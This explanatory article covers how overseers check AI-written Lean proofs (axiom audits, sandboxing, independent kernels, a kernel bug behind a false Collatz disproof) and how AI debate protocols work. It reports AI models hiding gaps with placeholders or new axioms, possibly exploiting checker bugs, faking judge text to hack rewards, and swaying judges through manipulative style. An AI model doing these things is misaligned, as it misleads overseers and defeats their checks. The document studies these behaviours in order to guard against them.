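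It helps if someone other than the prover wrote the statement before the proof existed, because nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has this advantage. For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), Axiom's system received the conjecture in ordinary language and wrote both the Lean statement and the proof, so the statement needs closer reading. Statements written in advance can also be wrong. An AI system proved a formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems from the Google DeepMind collection, but the statement turned out to contain an unintended extra condition. The proof didn't use that condition, so the result still held.

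## Running the proof checker

Once an overseer is satisfied with a formal statement, software can check its proof. A passed check is the best available evidence that a theorem is true, but it can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an out-of-date copy of a second checker both accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture.

### What a kernel does

Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every expression has a type; the type of 5, for example, is "natural number". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression whose type is that statement. A proof of "*A* implies *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of every expression in it, confirming that each function is applied to an argument of the right type and that the whole proof has the statement as its type.

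Step 4 of the chatbot's argument about primes shows how a bad proof fails. Mathlib contains a theorem that every multiple of both *m* and *n* is a multiple of *mn*, but applying it requires a proof that *m* and *n* have no common factor greater than 1. That proof is easy to supply for 8 and 3, but none exists for 4 and 6, and the kernel rejects anything offered in its place.

People and AI systems rarely write out complete proofs of this kind. They write short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and other parts of Lean expand these into a full proof. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system's reliability does not depend on those other parts, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A faulty tactic or AI model may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a bad proof pass. The kernel receives only the proof, with no information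 about its author, so it checks a chatbot's proof exactly as it would check a mathematician's.

Anyone who trusts the kernel also has to trust its logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that type theory was one response to Bertrand Russell's paradox of 1901, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In type theory, writing down such a set is a grammatical error. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recount earlier research showing that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when standard set theory plus an axiom about very large infinite sets is. They go further and prove that the two systems have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore be a problem for set theorists as well as for Lean's users.

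### Four questions about a Lean proof

Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove the theorem its author says it proves. Xena, a blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists four questions to ask before believing that a proof "is checked in Lean", particularly if AI wrote the code.

1. Does the formal statement match the original theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated, and from which axioms?
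4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A reader who knows the subject has to answer the first question, for the reasons given in the discussion of translation. Software can do most of the work of answering the other three.

Compiling the code is the basic test, and an overseer should run AI-written code only in a sandbox, which is software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Lean runs tactics, which are programs, while it compiles a file, so a file could in principle delete data or interfere with Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as "malicious", its term for code that may try to mislead the user or compromise the system. If such code takes over the computer, no later check on that computer can be trusted. The safest arrangement is to compile the code in a sandbox, export the finished proof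 as plain data, and check that data outside the sandbox.

Whether a file compiles also depends on the version of Lean. The website Artificial Wasteland, written by instances of an AI model, applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two of them no longer compiled under the newest release, according to the site's *The Footprint Moved*. Both needed only small repairs, with no change to any statement. But only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for rerunning the checks named the Lean version to use. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) treats versioning as part of maintaining trust, and argues that producing proofs is not enough to give a community formal mathematics it can rely on and reuse.

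The third question is what the proof assumes. An AI system that can't prove a difficult lemma might write "sorry" instead of a proof, or declare the lemma to be a new axiom. The rest of the proof may then follow correctly. Lean displays a blue double tick beside a proved theorem even if an earlier lemma has only a placeholder.

To find such gaps, an overseer can type `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. Lean lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by earlier lemmas. A placeholder appears in the list as `sorryAx`. Most ordinary mathematics uses at most three standard axioms.

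| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| `Quot.sound` | Treating equivalent objects as one, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 |
| `Classical.choice` | Picking a member of any collection that is not empty |

According to the Lean Language Reference, any other name means that the theorem holds only if the additional assumption it refers to is true. In versions up to 4.28, one such name was `Lean.trustCompiler`, which meant that the kernel had accepted the result of a calculation from compiled code without checking it.

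Large projects can automate this audit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a proof in the theory of quantum computation for which language models wrote all the Lean code. The project's files contain 68 automatic tests that check whether selected results use only standard axioms, and 228 that check selected results for unproved steps. People, including an author of a paper on which the work is based, still audited the final statement and its definitions.

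A change in which of the three standard axioms Lean lists is no cause for alarm. Artificial Wasteland has a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.35 listed two axioms and Lean 4.36 listed all three, although the file and its meaning were the same. The newer release used a different proof of a routine fact.

A file can also prove something other than the theorem it displays, because Lean lets authors define their own notation. A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation, the overseer supplies one file with a trusted statement and no proof, another with the submitted proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly the trusted statement. The overseer still has to get that statement right and describe it accurately afterwards. For example, six kernels accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files, but 13 sentences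 on the site overstated what the files proved.

### The false disproof of July 2026

The fourth question became urgent because of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the numbers are 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no placeholders. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

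*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the two kernels had unrelated bugs. The official kernel omitted a check when handling one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, and the false proof exploited both gaps. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Both bugs were programming mistakes, so the episode gives no reason to doubt Lean's logic.

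De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as both kernels are up to date. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a cybersecurity AI system to find several more mistakes in the official kernel, which the developers fixed. The independent kernel nanoda caught all of them, which supports de Moura's conclusion.

By October, Lean came with a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the command's strictest mode, which uses the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

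The consistency proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each Lean expression as a set, so that every proved statement is true of those sets. No interpretation makes a contradiction true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This rules out programming mistakes like those in the official kernel and nanoda.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions. One is that the set theory containing the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Another is that the official kernel correctly accepted con-leche's proof. Con-leche was written because of bugs in that kernel, but a bug would matter here only if con-leche's own proof happened to rely on it. Rechecking that proof with a different kernel would reduce the risk further.

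The proof also doesn't cover the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a running program, or the other software that program needs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler mistake that affects one is very unlikely to affect the other in the same way.

This effort is partly a response to the fear that AI agents would look for bugs in the checker when they couldn't find a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the fear theoretical. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had.

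Breitner is well placed to hear of such cases, but he could not have heard of an exploit that nobody noticed. Training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof would reward an exploit as much as a real proof. Checking a project of ordinary size with a second kernel takes so little effort that an overseer has no good reason to skip it.

### Checking Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

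On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hales reports that it wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, has around 500,000 lines and took people about 20 years of work in total.

According to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), the model followed a 1995 account of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Buzzard, who was formalising a more modern proof, agreed to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox on his own computer, which quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

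The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test, because nobody had a written proof to compare with the code. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every point where this function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean. It came with a four-page note but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

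Buzzard's first question was easy to answer because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the other checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) gives the results as of late that evening.

| Check | Result |
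|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the statement with Mathlib's | Match |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all files |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean, another independent kernel | Accepted all files, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
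| con-leche, newest version | Accepted in just over three minutes |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean 4.36 | Declined |

The two kernels that declined did not support one kind of definition in the proof. When a kernel does not accept a proof, an overseer should find out whether it found an error or lacked support for something in the proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof matched the official one byte for byte. An altered library could have changed what the statement meant.

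The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they were fully confident the proof is correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and con-ron and several other checkers had accepted it. The checkers used the exported file, so hostile code in the original files could not have affected their results.

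Much larger proofs may be harder to recheck. De Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external kernels can't handle that size. His team is working on checkers that can process a library in parts.

### Doubts about the verdict

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published two days after the report of the Lean bug, Paulson (2026) blames the kernel's design. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, objects that Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition. Isabelle constructs such definitions outside the kernel from a few simple principles, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs too, and recommends the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to anyone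 whose main concern is avoiding false proofs.

Lean's developers have moved some way towards his position. Breitner wrote a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated definitions from a few basic ones, and his colleagues are simplifying the kernel's logic.

Paulson also objects to Lean storing complete proofs. A design that goes back to Robin Milner makes this unnecessary, because the programming language lets code create a theorem only through the kernel's rules. Supporters of stored proofs say that independent programs can recheck them. Paulson replied that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that also fails when your own car breaks down.

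That argument became much weaker within days, because nanoda caught every further bug that Selsam found. Someone had gone looking for those bugs, so Paulson could still say that no independent checker has protected an ordinary user from a bug. But stored proofs also let people check the Riemann proof with several unrelated programs without running Alpöge's code. An overseer with an AI-written proof needs to be able to do this, and it seems worth the extra memory.

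DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a broader attack, prompted by OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. They and Perlis had made a similar case in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), arguing that formal verification of software would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal as the 1979 paper, credits them with excellent observations but objects that they offered a false choice between ignoring verification and the most naive faith in it.

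DeMillo and Lipton's new paper raises three objections. The first is about specification, or whether the formal statement is the right one. Leonhard Euler's formula says that a solid with *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* flat faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Euler had not thought of such shapes, and they say mathematicians needed another hundred years to find a definition that excludes them. A machine could likewise produce a flawless proof based on the wrong definition.

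That risk is real, as the mistranslated statements described earlier show, but the example also counts in favour of formal proof. If someone had tried to prove Euler's formula in Lean with a definition that allowed cavities, the proof would have failed and exposed the problem. The Riemann hypothesis is surely interesting, and several kernels have accepted its proof, contrary to DeMillo and Lipton's further prediction that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*".

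The second objection is that checking never ends, because someone has to check the checker. DeMillo and Lipton list what they think a mathematician must trust: the AI model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, Lean's kernel, the compiler and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compiler can secretly insert harmful code, so reading a program's source code is not enough to show that the program can be trusted.

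The first item doesn't belong on the list, because the kernel checks the proof itself, and the translation affects only whether the statement is right. DeMillo and Lipton are correct that some trust is unavoidable for the remaining items. But several kernels written in different languages and run on different people's computers leave much less to trust than a single kernel does, because Thompson's hidden code would have to make all of them accept the same bad proof.

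Two pieces of their evidence are also weaker than they suggest. They cite OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts as a sign that the automated pipeline is fragile, but Xena notes that none had been formalised in Lean. They attribute nanoda's failure in July to "shared architectural blind spots", but de Moura found two unrelated bugs.

Their most serious worry is about shared libraries. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one false lemma in a library that everyone uses could make every statement provable. A repaired or independent kernel can recheck an entire library, which takes under two minutes for Mathlib. But rechecking helps only if people do it, and it only checks proofs. A wrong definition would pass every kernel and change the meaning of each theorem that used it.

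The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a milder doubt in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but says that this is basically an appeal to authority. For him, knowing that a theorem is true means having studied the proof and become convinced by it. He argues that Lean can mechanise the sceptic who challenges each step, but that its certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for a human one.

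Most people who accept the Riemann proof rely on others, much as they do when they accept the written proof of the classification of finite simple groups. With a formal proof, though, anyone who doubts the authorities can rerun their check. Sutherland published the exported file with instructions, and the fastest check takes under four minutes with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 processor threads. A sceptic who runs it no longer relies on Sutherland's report, but still doesn't know why the theorem is true.

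### Complaints about understanding

DeMillo and Lipton's third objection would apply even if the statement and the kernel were perfect. They argue that a proof is useful because other people absorb its ideas and apply them elsewhere. If nobody can read a proof, people learn only whether it was verified, and DeMillo and Lipton consider such a proof effectively worthless.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof can be formally correct without doing what mathematicians need proofs to do, and that some incorrect attempts have been exceptionally valuable. They conclude that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. They also cite a 1999 thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought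 it would doom mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while searching for proofs.

These are good reasons for mathematicians to want more than a certificate. The Lean and Mathlib communities have no doubt that the Riemann proof is correct, but they still look forward to work that explains its ideas. However, the fact that nobody understands a proof is not evidence that its conclusion is false, so an overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can set this objection aside.

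A yes-or-no answer from the checker can also be very useful. Alpöge's code proves the analogous hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. Gary Miller and Eric Bach had shown decades earlier that if this hypothesis is true, every odd number *n* that is not prime has a witness no larger than 2(ln *n*)², where ln is the natural logarithm. The Miller–Rabin test therefore no longer has to rely on random picks. About 9,500 short calculations now settle with certainty whether a 30-digit number is prime, and nobody has to understand the 17 million lines of code to use this test.

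## Having AI systems argue against each other

A proof checker can handle millions of lines, but only after someone has translated the argument into a formal language. An argument that a change to a large computer program is safe, or that the medical literature supports using a drug, may be too long to read and may rest on judgements that nobody knows how to formalise. For such cases, researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model. The judge examines only the point on which the debaters finally disagree.

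### How a debate narrows a claim

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In its recursive form, one system makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims that together support it. The opponent picks a subclaim to attack, and the first system breaks that one down further. This repeats until the remaining subclaim is simple enough for a judge to decide. If that subclaim is false, the opponent wins.

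*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that has rewritten part of a large program. An opposing system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function line by line, and the opponent disputes a single line, which calls a standard library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the program.

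Debate can greatly reduce how much of an argument the judge has to check. If every claim splits into two and the debate lasts 20 rounds, the judge examines only one of the more than one million final subclaims in the full argument.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can reach the right verdict on every problem in the class PSPACE. The judge's working time may grow only polynomially with the length of the question, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Later work extended the result to answers whose supporting argument is exponentially long, provided a person could judge each step.

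The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent always knows which subclaim is false. It also assumes that the judge decides the last subclaim correctly and that one of the debaters is honest. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call the honesty requirement a strong assumption.

### When nobody can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people played both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, or made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers found rules to counter these tactics. The rule against ambiguity, for example, lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, and quote any inconsistency to the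 judge.

Researchers studying debate between AI systems found no debate rule that guards against what they call obfuscated arguments. In these arguments for a false conclusion, both debaters may know that something is wrong, but neither can find the false step.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime. A test such as Miller–Rabin shows this quickly without revealing any factors. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these subclaims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, which existing computers can't do. The honest debater can only reply that one of the subclaims is wrong, without saying which.

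Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that primality tests are much easier to check than claims about factors. The physics arguments worried them more, because honest and dishonest ones looked alike. They mapped out two honest arguments, and less than half of the structure contained about 30 subclaims. On the final subclaim the debaters disagreed about most, one was nearly certain and the other was 96 per cent confident. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a detail to side with the honest debater.

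A larger example shows why this defeats the judge. Suppose a false claim depends on 1,000 subclaims all being true, and exactly one is false. If neither debater knows which, the opponent can only pick at random, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it in each debate. It would take about 3,000 debates with independent random picks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Even a judge who never checked the same subclaim twice would need 950 checks for the same chance, nearly the whole argument.

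High confidence in each subclaim doesn't solve the problem. If the judge is 99.9 per cent sure of each of 1,000 independent subclaims, the probability that all are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A dishonest opponent can use the same arithmetic against a sound argument by insisting that it must go wrong somewhere. A judge who samples a few subclaims will almost certainly find them all true, whether the argument is sound or has one false subclaim.

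Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be either short compared with the available computing power or robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its parts fail. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by making the debater write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. In the software example, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, so the protocol gives up most of the savings in effort that made debate attractive.

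### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the opponent no longer has to find the false subclaim. Instead, the prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether that probability is too high or too low, and breaks the subclaim down in the next round.

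In the corrected version of 2026, the prover's reward in a round is proportional to

*s*(*v* − *p*).

Here *p* is the probability the estimator gave the current claim in the previous round. The prover chooses *s*, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". A program draws random answers to the new subclaims, using the estimator's new probabilities, and sets *v* to 1 if those answers make the current claim true and to 0 if they don't. In the last round, *v* is the judge's verdict instead. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise each round. The estimator can therefore lose by contradicting its own earlier probabilities or by disagreeing with the judge.

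The 1,000 subclaims discussed earlier can be arranged in ten groups, each containing ten subgroups of ten subclaims. The estimator suspects that one subclaim is false but cannot tell which. It rejects the overall claim and states that exactly one group is faulty, with all ten equally likely. Each group then has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, but the chance that all ten are sound is zero, which is consistent with rejecting the overall claim. Whichever group the prover picks, the estimator can continue in the same way, giving each subgroup a 99 per cent chance of being sound and each subclaim a 99.9 per cent chance, without contradicting itself.

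At the end, the judge examines one subclaim. If the prover has said that 99.9 per cent is too low a probability for that subclaim, it gains 0.001 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is will gain 999 times for every loss, so its average reward is exactly zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For every prover, there is an estimator that needs not much more computing power than the prover and whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. Their bound on the estimator's size grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so each round can contain only a few subclaims. The proof also doesn't show developers how to build the estimator, because its procedure corrects the probabilities by comparing them with the true answers. Developers have to hope that ordinary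 training will produce a similar estimator.

### Why a true claim can still lose

Now suppose all 1,000 subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before. The honest prover picks any subclaim, says 99.9 per cent is too low, and gains 0.001. A dishonest prover with an obfuscated argument would gain the same amount in 999 debates out of 1,000, so the overseer would need thousands of debates to tell the two provers apart.

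Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A step in an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. When *ρ* is small, a small chance of error in each subclaim leads to only a small chance of error in the conclusion.

If ten subclaims must all be true, *ρ* is 10, because a 10 per cent doubt about each could mean that one of them is certainly false. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, errors would have to affect a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, to overturn it. A doubt of less than 25 per cent about each study therefore can't make the conclusion certainly false, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

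Unstable arguments can lead the overseer to reject true claims but not to accept false ones. An honest prover with a stable argument earns at least a known minimum on average, so the overseer can treat a lower average as a failure. If the only argument for a true claim is unstable, an honest prover may fall below the minimum, and the overseer then rejects a correct conclusion. A prover that usually gives false answers falls below it whether or not its arguments are stable.

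The 2025 version defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 article, Barnes said she was impressed by the protocol's mathematics but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always thought the difficulty was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and anyone can be safe by refusing both. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested that most people who knew of the problem should find the result significant, since many had not realised that the problem threatened only usefulness, not safety.

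Her comment still applies to the corrected version. Every step of a proof has to hold, so a long proof is about as unstable as an argument can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check the mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

### How many judgements a debate needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol in which the opponent can either show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random. The opponent uses the structure of the argument to calculate how often to pick each subclaim, so it doesn't need to know which ones are false.

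Their example is a claim that holds if most of 99 papers support it. Suppose the first debater cites 66 papers as support. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Checking one of the 66 at random finds such a paper about 26 per cent of the time, and ten checks find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If the debater cites only 50 papers, a single bad one leaves the debater without a majority, but the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

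If a debate has *d* rounds and each is *ρ*-stable, it exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. Three rounds of two-thirds majorities among 99 pieces of evidence involve 970,299 final subclaims, but *ρ* is 4, so each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 debates raise that chance to 95 per cent. For the 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, *ρ* is 10, so the chance in one debate is only 1 in 1,000.

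The guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover–estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. Any protocol of this kind needs at least 900 human judgements to be right 95 per cent of the time about the 1,000 subclaims.

That limit applies when the only way to learn what the judge would decide is to ask the judge. It need not apply to mathematical steps, because the rules for judging them are public and a computer can apply them. Debate therefore saves the least effort on long chains of steps that only a person can judge.

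### Training systems to debate

The theorems describe debaters that already play well, but real systems have to learn how. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators on questions about long passages of text. They report that the systems exploited weaknesses in their opponents or settled into strategies that revealed nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed close to 50 per cent. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

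Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn. Their measurements are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the models barely learned anything. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, and the models were small, with 1 to 8 billion weights. The debates were shallow, and none tested obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say the result doesn't refute the protocol, but it does show that rewarding good play doesn't necessarily produce it.

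Training has worked better with a simpler kind of debate. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. When the model worked alone, it soon learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text written as if by the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling.

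The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with an answer key.

In early trials, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer objections. It won almost every time until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will usually learn to fool current judges unless something restricts them. They scored only final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic helps a judge reject a faulty proof of a true result.

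### Whether a critic helps the judge

A second model can help even without special training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which only the model that wrote the answer defends it. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, adding a critic made no difference.

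The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings of critic and judge are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test for both conditions in advance on problems with known answers. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the results, so one independent critique was enough.

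Earlier results were mixed and depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. In 2022, short debates didn't improve people's accuracy. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't read, but it gave no consistent advantage when the judge had the same information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also notes that most of the encouraging findings come from judges who lacked the reference material. Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

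Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people in all. The questions were about little-known technologies, and the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. In the main debate condition, the share of correct judgements rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference chance could explain.

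Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so part of the rise may come from misinformed people becoming unsure. More than two-fifths were still wrong after the debate. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

Weaker AI judges didn't benefit reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. An overseer who uses a small model as a judge should therefore test it first.

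Persuasive style also affects human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two AI systems. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or extra length. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater might have less effect. But training that rewards a debater for winning also rewards it for finding such manipulations.

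None of these experiments with judges tests debate's main promise, because the arguments were short and the judge read the whole exchange. Barnes argued in her discussion with Irving that experiments should test whether debate gets the right answer with very high reliability, not whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin. The results with human judges fall far short of that standard.

### What the judge may conclude from a win

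When an argument survives a debate, the judge has confirmed only the subclaim at the end of one path. How much this should raise confidence in the argument depends on the debate's false acceptance rate. The table applies Bayes' rule to an argument that was 70 per cent likely to be sound before the debate. It assumes that sound arguments always survive and that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Debate | Chance that a flawed argument survives | Confidence after it survives |
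|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subclaims, one false, one random path | 99.9% | 70% |
| The same, 1,000 random paths | 37% | 86% |
| 66 of 99 papers alleged to agree, one random check | 74% | 76% |
| The same, ten random checks | 5% | 98% |
| An opponent that finds nine flaws in ten | 10% | 96% |

Debate therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, that the judge can check one by one. It also suits a long deduction if the opponent is good at locating errors in such arguments. An overseer can measure that skill by planting errors in similar arguments and counting how many the opponent finds. Without such a test, the opponent's failure to object is weak evidence that the deduction is sound.

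Irving explained in the same discussion that the prover may be able to hide a flaw from an opponent that is weaker or very different, so the theory assumes two similar systems. But similar models may accept the same false step, and then neither will point it out.

If the opponent exposes a false subclaim in a deduction, the judge has enough reason to reject the argument, but not its conclusion. When an argument draws on many studies, its conclusion may survive one bad study, though vouching for that study counts against the first debater.

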